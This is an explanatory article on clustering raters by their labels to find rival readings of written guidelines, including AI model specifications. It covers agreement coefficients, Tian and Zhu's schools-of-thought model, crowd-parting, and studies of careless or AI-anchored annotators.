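# Grouping raters by their labels to find rival readings of a guideline

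## Raters, written provisions and the table of labels

Rater grouping is a way of studying how people or AI models apply a written rule. Several raters judge the same cases against the same text, and an analyst looks for sets of raters who agree with one another more than with the other raters. The analysis needs only the judgments, so it works on anonymous data, without the raters' ages, politics or stated reasons. Researchers in computational linguistics and crowdsourcing (paying many people online to do small tasks) have used it on hate speech, emotional tone and the names that occur in tweets. It is now also relevant to AI companies, several of which publish documents on how their models should behave. Checking a model against such a document means judging many replies, clause by clause.

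The unit of study is the provision, a single written rule or clause that raters apply to cases. Examples include a clause in an AI model's behaviour specification and a line in a linguist's manual for student annotators. A rater is a person or an AI model that judges whether a case complies with a provision.

### Who labels, and why

Researchers ask several people to label the same material mostly because they have no answer key. Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that the guidelines should define a correct label for each case, but the only existing labels are those the annotators produce, so there is nothing to check them against. Researchers therefore check whether different people produce consistent labels, which is a weaker test than checking whether the labels are correct. The annotators must follow written guidelines and work alone, because otherwise their agreement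 might come from discussing a hard case rather than from the guidelines. If agreement is too low, the researchers revise the guidelines and test again. Once it is high enough, a single annotator can label the rest.

High agreement does not make the labels right. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare annotators to two witnesses of the same event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

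AI developers have adopted this routine and added AI models as raters. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tests models against its published Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses, and each prompt comes with a short rubric on what compliance would mean in that case. People label sample replies as compliant or noncompliant, and the researchers compare those labels with the rubric's verdicts. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, then scores the replies of the models under test. When a rubric and a human label conflict, reviewers decide whether the error is in the rubric, the grader's interpretation of it or the human label.

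An ambiguous clause in the Spec is not on that list, although OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) had already described the Spec as "inherently underspecified". That project compared the rankings of about 1,000 people with those of an AI model that ranked replies according to the Spec, and the two agreed roughly 80% of the time. The people ranked replies by their own preferences rather than by the Spec, so their rankings are not compliance labels.

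In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google documents and used AI judges throughout to mark as true or false whether a reply adhered to a statement. A reading is an interpretation of a provision definite enough to settle which label each case should get, and one of their results helps to illustrate this. OpenAI's statement on imminent harm asks the assistant to try to prevent the harm, but also to disclaim expertise and keep to generic advice. Some replies explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them noncompliant. Ahmed and colleagues object that CPR would prevent the harm, and that the judges followed the narrow language of the statement and missed its spirit. Those replies fail if the statement is read by its wording but pass if it is read by its purpose.

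### From a label table to a score

A label table records raters' judgments, with one row per rater and one column per case. For compliance, each filled cell holds either a flag (the rater sees a violation) or a pass. Tables from human raters usually have gaps, because few people label everything. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GoEmotions, a well-known dataset on emotion in text, some annotators labelled 3 items and others up to 4,800.

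The simplest way to compare two rows is percent agreement, the share of cases on which the two raters give the same label. However, raters can agree by chance, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio describe a task in which 95% of the items belong to one of two categories. Two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90.5%, of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Compliance data are often skewed toward one label too. OpenAI's test found compliance rates between 72% and 89%, depending on the model.

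Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two raters, corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce if each rater kept to their own overall mix of labels but assigned them without regard to the case:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

where $p_{1k}$ is the share of cases to which rater 1 gives label $k$, and likewise for rater 2. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse. In Artstein and Poesio's worked case two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests. They agree on 70. One coder calls 30 of them statements and the other 40, so chance alone gives 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is 0.16/0.46, about 0.35. The respectable-looking 70% has shrunk by half.

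For more than two raters the usual choice is Fleiss' kappa. It starts from the cases. If $n$ raters judge each case and $n_{ik}$ of them give case $i$ the label $k$, the agreement on that case is the share of rater pairs who match:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)$$

$\bar P$, the average of $P_i$ over all cases, replaces $p_o$. Expected agreement is $P_e = \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of all raters' pooled labels that are $k$. Then $\kappa_F = (\bar P - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$. Cohen's coefficient uses a separate distribution of labels for each rater, so $\kappa_F$ is not quite a many-rater version of it, despite the name.

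In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three AI judges each read the whole Model Spec and judged 5,000 replies from OpenAI models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the replies, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of the replies, with average agreement of about 0.72. Flags make up 40% of all labels, so $P_e$ is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.42. Artstein reports that computational linguists generally want more than 0.8 before they call an annotation reliable.

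### What clustering does with distances

Each coefficient reduces its labels to one number, which doesn't show who agreed with whom. Clustering the raters does show this. Clustering sorts items, in this case raters, into groups whose members are closer to one another than to the items outside. For each pair of raters, Belay and colleagues take the cases both have labelled, compute an agreement score (Cohen's kappa, where each case gets a single label) and subtract it from 1 to get a distance. Raters who agree perfectly are at distance 0, and raters who usually disagree are far apart. An algorithm then searches the table of distances for a division that keeps the distances inside each group small. With eleven annotators of Nigerian Pidgin posts, this produced groups of three, three and five people.

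Belay and colleagues set the number of groups to three because that was the fewest labels any case received, rather than inferring the number from the pattern of labels. The algorithm returns three groups whether or not the raters fall into camps. Separate tests are needed to check whether the groups are stable, meaning that they reappear with other raters or new cases.

### Six raters and a rule on medical advice

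Take an invented provision, "do not give personal medical advice", and six replies from a chatbot. Replies 1 to 3 concern the user's own condition; one of them might tell the user that the rash looks like eczema and can wait a week. Replies 4 to 6 answer general questions but name a dose, such as the usual amount of ibuprofen for an adult. Raters 1 to 3 take "personal" to mean "about this user" and flag replies 1 to 3. Raters 4 to 6 think that a dose is something a person can act on at once, and flag any reply that names one. Call the result the two-camp table (F is a flag, a dash is a pass):

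| Two-camp table | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | Reply 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | F | F | F | – | – | – |
| Rater 2 | F | F | F | – | – | – |
| Rater 3 | F | F | F | – | – | – |
| Rater 4 | – | – | – | F | F | F |
| Rater 5 | – | – | – | F | F | F |
| Rater 6 | – | – | – | F | F | F |

Now suppose that the same six people had labelled the replies differently, with a new trio behind the flags each time:

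| Mixed table | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | Reply 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | F | F | – | – | F | F |
| Rater 2 | F | – | F | – | F | – |
| Rater 3 | F | – | – | F | – | F |
| Rater 4 | – | F | F | – | – | F |
| Rater 5 | – | F | – | F | – | – |
| Rater 6 | – | – | F | F | F | – |

Every reply in both tables splits the raters three to three, so agreement on each reply is (3 × 2 + 3 × 2)/(6 × 5) = 0.4, as is the average over the six replies. Half of all labels are flags, so expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.4 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.2 for both tables, the lowest value possible with six raters.

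The six raters form fifteen pairs, and agreement is spread across them quite differently in the two tables. In the two-camp table, six pairs agree on all six replies and the other nine agree on none. In the mixed table, no pair agrees on all six or on none. Raters 2 and 6 agree most often, on four replies, while two pairs agree on one reply and the other twelve on two or three. Fleiss' formula gives the same answer for both tables because it uses only the number of flags and passes on each reply. As Artstein and Poesio note, a table of such counts no longer records which rater gave which judgment.

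A clustering algorithm, by contrast, uses the whole set of distances. If it has to divide the raters into two groups of three, the two-camp table has one obvious split. In the mixed table, six of the ten possible splits tie for the highest agreement within groups. The algorithm would still return one of the six, but that grouping would be meaningless.

Grouping shows whether the same raters consistently agree with each other, which a disagreement score does not. With the two-camp table, an editor could ask each camp for its reasons and add a sentence on doses to the provision. With the mixed table, the editor would have no consistent camps to ask.

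The effect also occurs in real tables, though less cleanly. Artstein reports on five annotators who judged machine-written sentences. Their overall Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.708, but alpha for pairs ranged from 0.593 to 0.801, and one annotator differed somewhat from the other four. Artstein adds that this does not make the outlier a worse annotator. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), on finding arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, reports a starker case. Under the same guidelines, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of text, mainly because different annotators labeled different batches. Three of the five annotators agreed closely (kappa up to 0.803 for a pair), and the batches assigned to those three scored well.

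### What might hold a group together

A trio like that is a rater group, which means only that its members' labels agree with one another more than with other raters' labels. The term doesn't imply any particular cause. One possible cause is careless labelling, which means giving labels without applying the provision. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists inattention and fatigue among the sources of label noise, a mismatch between the label a rater reports and what the rater thinks. Raters who guess at random seldom form a group, because they don't agree with anyone in particular, but raters who pass every reply to finish early do form one, because their labels are identical and the distance between them is 0.

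Some raters apply the provision and still disagree, which is more interesting. Crowdsourcing researchers call such groups of raters schools of thought, and Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, built a statistical model that allows for them. The model is meant for tasks with several valid answers, where workers cluster around those answers while the answers of unreliable workers scatter. Their definition also covers tasks that people can misinterpret, which makes it too loose for judging a rule. In a stricter sense, a school of thought is a group of raters who share a reading that the provision's text allows. Kairam and Heer (2016), in *Parting Crowds*, likewise looked for interpretations that were "divergent, but valid". But somebody has to decide which interpretations are valid. Rhinehart (2018), in *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations*,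 argues that some items have a range of acceptable labels, while other labels are unacceptable however many people give them.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a diagnostic for whether a labelling task has a single shared truth or structured differences between individuals. A further question is how far a stable group of raters shows that a written provision is ambiguous. One view is that such groups are schools of thought, each with a reading the words permit, so the text needs repair. Another is that a group may share a misreading that the text or the task instructions rule out, so the raters need correcting and the provision may be clear. A third is that the raters themselves differ in strictness (a general tendency to find violations, whatever the provision) or in values, so the same people are likely to divide again under a better-worded rule.

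## The view that rater groups are schools of thought

The main argument for treating rater groups as schools of thought is that close agreement on hard cases is unlikely to be a coincidence. Two raters who label twelve cases by tossing coins will match on all twelve about once in 4,096 tries, and three will match about once in 17 million. Raters who match that closely must therefore share something. If they have read the provision and are trying to apply it, the obvious explanation is that they understand it the same way. Slips of attention are a less likely explanation, because different people usually slip on different cases.

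Matching labels show only that the raters have something in common, which may not be a reading the text allows. Researchers who hold this view have therefore looked at what the groups disagree about and whether they can state each group's understanding in a sentence.

### Trained annotators and the senses of a word

Dictionary senses are a convenient place to look for rival readings, because each is a short written definition that annotators must apply to real sentences. In *Anveshan*, Bhardwaj, Passonneau and colleagues (2010) had five or six trained annotators label 100 uses of each of ten common English words with several meanings. For each use, annotators chose among the senses in WordNet, an electronic dictionary with a definition and sample phrases for each sense, or answered that no sense applied. The nine senses of "long" include duration ("a long life"), distance ("a long road")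 and height.

Agreement depended heavily on the word. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for "time" and 0.67 for "long", but 0.46 for "show" and 0.37 for "know" and "say". The annotators were largely the same from word to word, and their training and software did not change, so Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that some senses are more subjective than others, or too close in meaning. This is a good reason to look at the text before blaming the raters.

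Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish three ways that low agreement on a word can arise. A few outliers may label differently from everyone else. Many annotators may choose between two senses more or less at random, which suggests that the definitions overlap. Or half of the annotators may always choose one sense where the other half always chooses another.

To see which of these has happened, Anveshan (a Sanskrit word for "search") compares how often each annotator used each sense. Let $P(s)$ be the share of one annotator's labels that went to sense $s$, and $Q(s)$ the same for another annotator. The distance between them is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

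$$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s P(s)\log\frac{P(s)}{M(s)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s Q(s)\log\frac{Q(s)}{M(s)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The measure is 0 when both annotators used the senses in the same proportions, and it increases as the proportions differ more. A similar measure compares each annotator with the average of the others to identify outliers.

With "long", one annotator answered "no sense applies" far more often than the rest, and alpha rose from 0.67 to 0.80 when the researchers left that person out. With "say", one annotator favoured the sense "expressing words" and another favoured "report or maintain", so Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that readers may confuse the two definitions. With "work", no annotator stood out. The annotators came closest to dividing into schools with "show". Two used its senses in similar proportions, two others resembled each other, and the fifth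 resembled none of the others. Alpha was 0.52 within one pair and 0.53 within the other, compared with 0.46 for all five.

Those pairs are weak evidence. Five annotators form ten pairs, some of which are bound to agree more than the average, and a margin of 0.06 or 0.07 is small. The distance also ignores which sentences received which sense. In the two-camp table on medical advice, all six raters flag half of the replies, so every pair would be at distance 0 and the distance would not reveal the camps. Bhardwaj and colleagues guard against this by also computing alpha for each pair, which compares the labels sentence by sentence.

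They also had 14 untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, label three of the words. Agreement was poor, with an alpha of 0.15 for "long", 0.25 for "fair" and 0.08 for "quiet". For "fair", however, they found five workers whose alpha was 0.61, higher than the 0.54 of the five trained annotators. Pooling the two groups lowered alpha to 0.43. Two schools of thought would produce this pattern, with more agreement within each group than between them. But they found the five workers by searching all subsets of the 14, which include 2,002 groups of five, so the best group would look coherent even if luck played a large part.

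Bhardwaj and colleagues also do not assume that a lasting split means the text is faulty. They write that if the same half of the annotators always went one way, the cause might be something about the annotators, such as their age.

### Criteria planted in advance

The dictionary study has no independent record of what each annotator took the senses to mean, so its groups are hard to check. Welinder, Branson and colleagues ran an experiment with such a record in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, also from 2010. They drew 200 pictures of "greebles", invented creatures of two classes, one shorter and yellower, the other taller and greener. They told some annotators to distinguish the classes by height and others by colour, and had 20 annotators label each picture.

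Their model places each picture $i$ at a point $x_i$ in a space with a few dimensions. Each annotator $j$ has a linear classifier of their own, made up of a direction $w_j$ and a threshold $\tau_j$:

$$P(\text{annotator } j \text{ answers yes to picture } i) = \Phi(w_j \cdot x_i - \tau_j)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The direction of $w_j$ represents what the annotator pays attention to, and its length represents how consistently they do so. The threshold $\tau_j$ represents how much it takes to get a yes. An algorithm searches for the points, vectors and thresholds that best fit the yes/no answers, which are its only input.

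The annotators' directions fell into two clusters that matched the two sets of instructions. A few annotators had the classes backwards because the colour instructions were ambiguous, and the model accounted for this by reversing the sign of their directions. So when raters apply different criteria, a method that isn't given the criteria can recover the groups from their labels.

Inferring schools of thought from rater groups is less safe. Welinder and colleagues also showed workers 240 photographs: 50 each of mallards, American black ducks, Canada geese and red-necked grebes, and 40 with no clearly visible bird. They asked 40 workers per photograph whether it contained a duck. At least three groups emerged. One accepted only the ducks, another ducks and grebes, and a third ducks, grebes and geese. These groups are as real as those in the greeble experiment, and each one's meaning of "duck"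 fits in a short phrase, but two of the three were wrong because grebes are not ducks. Welinder and colleagues call any such groups their model finds "schools of thought", which is a looser use of the term than the view needs.

### How Tian and Zhu's model works

Tian and Zhu doubted that very different tasks could be placed in a single space of features, as Welinder and colleagues do. Tian and Zhu's model uses only the distances between workers' answers. They use "task" to mean a group of questions, such as which of twelve photographs contain sky, and every worker completes every task. For a written rule, the equivalent of a task is one provision applied to a batch of cases.

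The model assumes that a worker who is consistent with many other workers on most tasks is reliable. It also assumes that the answers to a clear task form a few tight clusters, while the answers to a confusing one break into many small clusters. Tian and Zhu say the first assumption can fail if workers collude, or if a task is so hard that most people arrive at the same wrong answer. The second can fail if a task allows too few answers, because a single yes/no question can't produce more than two clusters however confusing it is. Bundling several questions into one task solves that problem. Twelve yes/no questions have 4,096 possible sets of answers, so workers who give similar sets are unlikely to have done so by chance.

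For each task, the model assumes that a Dirichlet process mixture generated the answers. One can picture the workers arriving one at a time. The first starts a group. Each later worker either joins an existing group, with probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one, with probability proportional to the concentration $\alpha$. The second worker joins the first with probability $1/(1+\alpha)$. The number of groups doesn't have to be fixed beforehand. Each group has a typical answer, drawn from a normal distribution with spread $\sigma_0$, and each member's answer is that typical answer plus noise with a smaller spread $\sigma$.

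*Linking two workers.* Let $D$ be the squared distance between two workers' answers. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, $D$ is simply the number of questions on which the two differ. If they belong to the same group, only noise separates them, and the difference on each question has variance $2\sigma^2$. If they belong to different groups, the variance is $2(\sigma^2 + \sigma_0^2)$. Bayes' rule weighs these two possibilities against each other. The odds against a common group are $\alpha$, the odds before anyone looks at the answers, multiplied by how much more likely $D$ is for workers in different groups than for workers in the same one. With $d$ questions, that ratio is

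$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2} \exp\!\left(\frac{D}{4\sigma^2} - \frac{D}{4(\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2)}\right)$$

Collecting the terms gives the link probability:

$$P(\text{same group} \mid D) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(bD+b_0)}, \qquad b = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{4\sigma^2(\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2)}, \qquad b_0 = \ln\alpha + \frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2}$$

With twelve yes/no questions, $\sigma = 0.2$, $\sigma_0 = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, we get $b = 1/(4 \times 0.04 \times 1.04)$, about 6.01, and $b_0 = 6\ln(0.04/1.04)$, about −19.55. The probability that two workers belong to the same group is above 0.99 if they differ on two answers, 0.82 if they differ on three, and 0.01 if they differ on four. So with these values, two workers are likely to be grouped together only if they differ on at most three of the twelve answers.

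The noise $\sigma$ controls that tolerance. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 and nothing else changes, workers who differ on five answers have a link probability of 0.90. At 0.01, the model links only workers with identical answers. Tian and Zhu choose $\sigma$ by hand and estimate $\alpha$ and $\sigma_0$ from the average distance between workers and the average size of their answers. They report that the ranking of workers barely changes when $\sigma$ is between 0.01 and 0.2.

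The formula treats each pair of workers in isolation, although in the full mixture model the other workers' answers also affect the probability that two people share a group. Tian and Zhu tested this shortcut on simulated data, with 500 tasks and 50 workers per setting, and its results closely matched the full model's. But the formula produces only pairwise probabilities, which don't always sort workers into separate groups. Suppose Ann and Ben differ on three answers, Ben and Cho differ on three others, and Ann and Cho therefore differ on six. Ben is probably in Ann's group and probably in Cho's, but Ann and Cho are almost certainly in different groups.

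*Expected group size.* Adding up a worker's link probabilities with everyone, including themselves (a probability of 1), gives the expected size of the worker's group on that task:

$$\tilde n_{ik} = \sum_j P(\text{workers } i \text{ and } j \text{ share a group on task } k)$$

The two tables on medical advice have the same Fleiss' kappa but different expected group sizes. With the same settings and six replies instead of twelve questions, every rater in the two-camp table has an expected group size of 3.0. In the mixed table, the expected group size is 1.1 for raters 2 and 6 and 1.0 for the other four, so each rater is practically alone.

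*Reliability and clarity.* The expected sizes fill a matrix with one row per worker and one column per task. Tian and Zhu approximate it by giving each worker a single number $\lambda_i$, the reliability, and each task a single number $\mu_k$, the clarity, so that

$$\tilde n_{ik} \approx \lambda_i\,\mu_k$$

Mathematicians call this a rank-1 factorisation. Singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, finds the two lists of numbers whose products come closest to the whole matrix. Reliable workers on clear tasks should end up in large groups, and unreliable workers or unclear tasks should make the groups smaller.

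### Nine tasks and 402 workers

Tian and Zhu tested the model on 402 Mechanical Turk workers, who each completed nine tasks. In three tasks, workers picked out the images that contained sky, a building or a computer from a set of twelve. In four, they counted objects in a single picture. In the other two, they chose the six most beautiful of twelve images.

| Task | Clarity |
|---|---|
| Count people (5) | 69.4 |
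| Find sky | 52.3 |
| Find buildings | 52.0 |
| Count animals (8) | 34.8 |
| Find computers | 28.1 |
| Count human-shaped figures (65) | 13.9 |
| Choose beautiful images, first set | 12.4 |
| Choose beautiful images, second set | 11.8 |
| Count apples (27) | 10.2 |

A worker with a reliability of 5 would thus have an expected group size of about 347 people for counting the five humans and about 51 for counting the apples.

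The products of reliability and clarity reproduced the matrix with a relative error of 0.27, which Tian and Zhu describe as 73% explained. The fit is respectable, but it is weak evidence about whether the workers form schools. If all workers were equally good and only the tasks differed, each column would repeat a single number, and the factorisation would fit perfectly. Some of the 73% therefore reflects differences in task difficulty, such as five people being easier to count than 27 apples.

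The apple-counting task also shows that a low clarity score can come from difficult cases as well as unclear wording, because the score measures only whether answers agree. "Count the apples" is hardly ambiguous, and the picture has a correct answer, but the apples vary in size and branches hide some of them. Workers understood the request but miscounted, so the task scored as less clear than either of the two that asked for an opinion about beauty.

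The groups themselves are better evidence for schools. The sky task was meant to be easy, with six images that contain sky and six that don't, yet a large group of workers did not count outer space, seen from the Moon, as sky. That reading is defensible, because "sky" can mean either what is overhead or the lit air above the Earth, and the instructions did not specify which. Some workers also accepted the glowing bluish ice of a cave ceiling as sky, which is much harder to defend. Both departures appear in the same table of links, and the links don't show which is a reading and which is a mistake.

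The picture with 65 figures gives a sharper example. Most workers who counted carefully arrived at 65, but a small group answered 0. Tian and Zhu presume that these workers did not regard drawings as humans. The workers gave no reasons, and answering 0 is also a quick way to avoid a tedious count, but another result in the same paper is evidence against laziness. Tian and Zhu ran Welinder and colleagues' method on the counting tasks and averaged the answers of the ten workers it rated highest. Depending on its random starting point, the method sometimes chose the people who had answered 0. On average, those workers counted 5 people, 8 animals and about 24 apples. The first two counts are exactly right, and the third equals the median of the whole crowd. These workers seem to have counted properly whenever they thought there was something to count. Few examples in this literature come closer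 to a school of thought in the strict sense, where careful people give an answer that follows from one reading of a word the instruction leaves open.

In the beauty tasks, the groups almost disappeared because nearly every worker made a different selection. There are 924 ways to choose six images out of twelve, and people with different tastes rarely pick the same six. This result supports the schools-of-thought view because it shows that subjectivity alone does not create groups. Workers cluster when a question has a few sensible interpretations, as with "sky" or "human", and scatter when each relies on personal taste. A group that forms among raters of a provision is therefore some evidence that they share an interpretation of it.

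Tian and Zhu's published pictures of the groups depend on the settings. To make the groups easier to see, they drew them with $\sigma = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 750$, but they used $\sigma = 0.2$ for the scores. With the drawing values, the link probability is only 0.79 for two workers who gave identical answers to all twelve questions, and 0.46 for two who differ on three. The groups in the pictures therefore have much less distinct boundaries than the groups used for the scores.

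### A small school looks unreliable

Tian and Zhu object that earlier models assume a single correct answer and so underrate workers who hold a reasonable minority opinion. Their own reliability score has a milder form of the same fault, because it rises with the size of the groups a worker belongs to. Of two equally careful schools, the larger always gets the higher score. They mention this as an advantage. Their method always rates the workers who counted 65 above those who counted 0, because the first group is larger, whereas Welinder and colleagues' method can favor either group.

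The preference makes sense for counting tasks, because group size evidently carries information about how careful workers are. Tian and Zhu estimated reliability from the five image-selection tasks alone. In most comparisons, the workers with the highest reliability scores gave much more consistent counts than those with the lowest. The five most reliable workers put the four totals at 65, 5, 8 and 26, against true values of 65, 5, 8 and 27. The average of all 402 workers was 53.7, 5.0, 9.9 and 22.9.

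When raters dispute the right reading of a written rule, the number who hold a reading doesn't settle whether the text allows it. The factorisation nonetheless gives a minority lower reliability scores, and the gap grows the more often the minority differs from the majority. Suppose 400 equally careful raters judge nine provisions. If 100 of them differ from the other 300 on one provision and everyone agrees on the remaining eight, the minority's reliability is only about 4% below the majority's. If the same 100 differ from the same 300 on all nine, each minority rater is always in a group of 100 and each majority rater in a group of 300, so the minority's score is exactly a third of the majority's. The penalty is therefore heaviest for minorities whose members consistently agree with one another, which are the groups that matter most to the schools-of-thought view.

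The clarity score also cannot distinguish two rival readings from one reading and a lot of noise. If 402 raters split into two camps of 201 over a provision, the average rater is in a group of 201. If 284 raters agree and the other 118 each answer in their own way, the average is again about 201 (284 × 284 plus 118, divided by 402). The difference matters to an editor, because the first case calls for a change to the text and the second perhaps for better raters.

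The objection doesn't apply to the first half of the method, because the link probabilities don't rank raters. A tight school of 100 appears as a block of high values, just as a school of 300 does, and a rater who guesses has no links. An analyst who wants to find readings can stop there without computing reliability. Tian and Zhu leave for later work a possible extension that gives each worker and task several factors instead of one. Very small schools remain a problem for either version, because five like-minded raters among 400 are hard to distinguish from five who happened to agree.

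### Parting the crowd

Kairam and Heer studied the groups themselves. Their approach, which they call crowd-parting, separates workers by shared patterns in their answers. They present it as an intermediate level of analysis. Examining each worker's labels separately produces too much detail to reveal the sources of disagreement, and merging everybody's labels erases them.

Kairam and Heer had workers annotate entities, marking the words that name things such as people, places and organisations, in a collection of Wikipedia articles and a collection of tweets. For each collection, they used an automated clustering method to sort the workers into subgroups. They then plotted the subgroups with principal components analysis, which reduces data with many dimensions to the few axes along which they vary most. The same plots showed experts' labels as a larger gold dot.

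No single cluster surrounded the dot for the expert labels in either collection, and the subgroups differed from those labels in systematic ways. If each worker's labels were the expert's labels plus random slips, we would expect the workers to gather around the dot, with the careful ones closest. Instead, they lay in clusters off to the side. On the schools-of-thought view, the definition of an entity leaves some points open, and the experts, who also had to interpret it, settled those points in one way while the groups of workers settled them in others.

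Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, describe the groups as differing in how conservatively or liberally workers interpret the category definitions, and they treat the interpretations as equally valid. In the invented sentence "The Korean minister flew to Geneva", a liberal annotator would mark "Korean" as an entity because it refers to a country, while a conservative one would mark only "Geneva" because "Korean" is an adjective. Unless the definition mentions adjectives, neither annotator has broken it. Whether such a habit counts as a reading or an error depends on the analyst's starting point. Nguyen, Lease and Wallace (2019), who also worked on named entities, built a model in *Explainable Modeling of Annotations in Crowdsourcing* that sorts a worker's departures from an estimated true label into kinds of mistake. For one of their workers,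 the largest cluster consisted mostly of missed nationality words.

The conservative and liberal groups in crowd-parting may have another explanation. An annotator who reads every category liberally may be generous with labels whatever the definition. Agreement within the liberal group would then reflect a shared temperament rather than a shared interpretation of these definitions. To separate the two explanations, one would need to know whether the same people also apply other definitions liberally.

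Haste could also explain the position of the expert dot. Hurried workers tend to miss entities more often than they invent them, so a crowd of them would mark too few and lie to one side of the experts even if everyone understood the definition in the same way. Haste would explain a shift of the whole crowd, but it would not so easily explain several distinct clusters, each with its own pattern of differences from the experts.

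A valid difference in interpretation may not come from the guideline's wording. In *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations*, Palomaki, Rhinehart and Tseng, partly following Kairam and Heer, name three sources of disagreement, which are differences between contributors (including their background knowledge and grasp of the task), the clarity of the labels, and ambiguity in the items themselves. Annotators may disagree about whether "Jordan was amazing" refers to a country or a basketball player, and a more precise definition of an entity wouldn't help, because the tweet itself is ambiguous. The wording is more likely to be the cause when the same split recurs across many items that are clear in themselves and have only the doubtful term in common. Schaekermann and colleagues cite an earlier study of crowd workers in which Chang and colleagues traced disagreement to incomplete or ambiguous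 category definitions. Chang and colleagues proposed that requesters spend less effort writing guidelines in advance and more studying the concepts that workers' answers reveal afterwards.

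## The view that rater groups share a mistake

Two raters can label twelve cases identically without much thought. Identical labels almost rule out coin tossing, but careless raters tend to give the more common label. Suppose two raters each pass 90% of replies and choose which ones to flag at random. They match on any one reply 82% of the time, and on all twelve about 9% of the time. Six such raters form fifteen pairs, so about one pair should match perfectly, even if none of the six has read the provision.

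Raters may agree closely because they share a mistake. In the bird experiment by Welinder and colleagues, the workers who accepted grebes as ducks agreed with one another because they were wrong about grebes in the same way. On the view discussed here, the members of many rater groups share a misreading of a clear rule or have not applied it at all, so redrafting would only make the rule longer.

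### Careless raters who agree perfectly

Take two raters who answer "complies" to all 100 replies without reading any. They agree every time, so observed agreement is 1. Each gives the label "complies" to every case, so the agreement expected by chance is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 as well, and Cohen's kappa becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{1 - 1}{1 - 1} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which has no value. The pair leaves an empty cell in the table of distances, and whoever runs the clustering has to fill it. With a kappa of 1, the two raters are at distance 0 and form the tightest group possible. With a kappa of 0, they are as far apart as two people who agree only by chance. A single stray click matters too. If the second rater flags one reply, observed agreement is 0.99, expected agreement is 1 × 0.99 = 0.99, and kappa is exactly 0.

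Percent agreement always has a value, but it flatters a rater who passes everything whenever most replies comply.

Many raters can be careless. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares people and AI models at deciding whether "they" is singular or plural, the researchers had to disregard 23 of 41 crowd workers because of inattention and poor work. They had paid all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Clustering the raw labels would have meant grouping raters whose work was mostly of doubtful quality.

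### Copied answers and shared AI models

Copying also produces tight groups, and shared errors can reveal it. Suppose two people each judge 100 yes/no cases and are right 90% of the time. If they work separately and no case is harder than another, they will both be wrong on about one case. If one copies from the other, they will both be wrong on about ten. An analyst who knows some of the right answers can see the difference, but without them, a copier looks the same as a rater who independently agrees with the other.

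Raters who consult the same AI model are in effect copying from a third party, even if they don't know of one another. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strong this effect can be. They paid 410 people to tag quotations from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people tagged each quotation. Some worked unaided, while others saw tags proposed by an AI model, which they could accept or ignore.

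In the New York data, a majority of the five unaided annotators chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 proposed. With the proposals on screen, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the interface presented them. All five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's tags unaided, and 38% when the interface had already highlighted them. One theme, that people based their decisions on data, went from 4 quotations to 19 when the annotators saw GPT-4's tags as text.

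These annotators were paying attention. They failed about 12% of the comprehension checks, and the model's suggestions did not significantly change that rate. Schroeder and colleagues point out that agreement scores necessarily rise when several annotators see the same suggestions, so a high score then indicates reliable labels only if the model understands each theme better than the annotators do.

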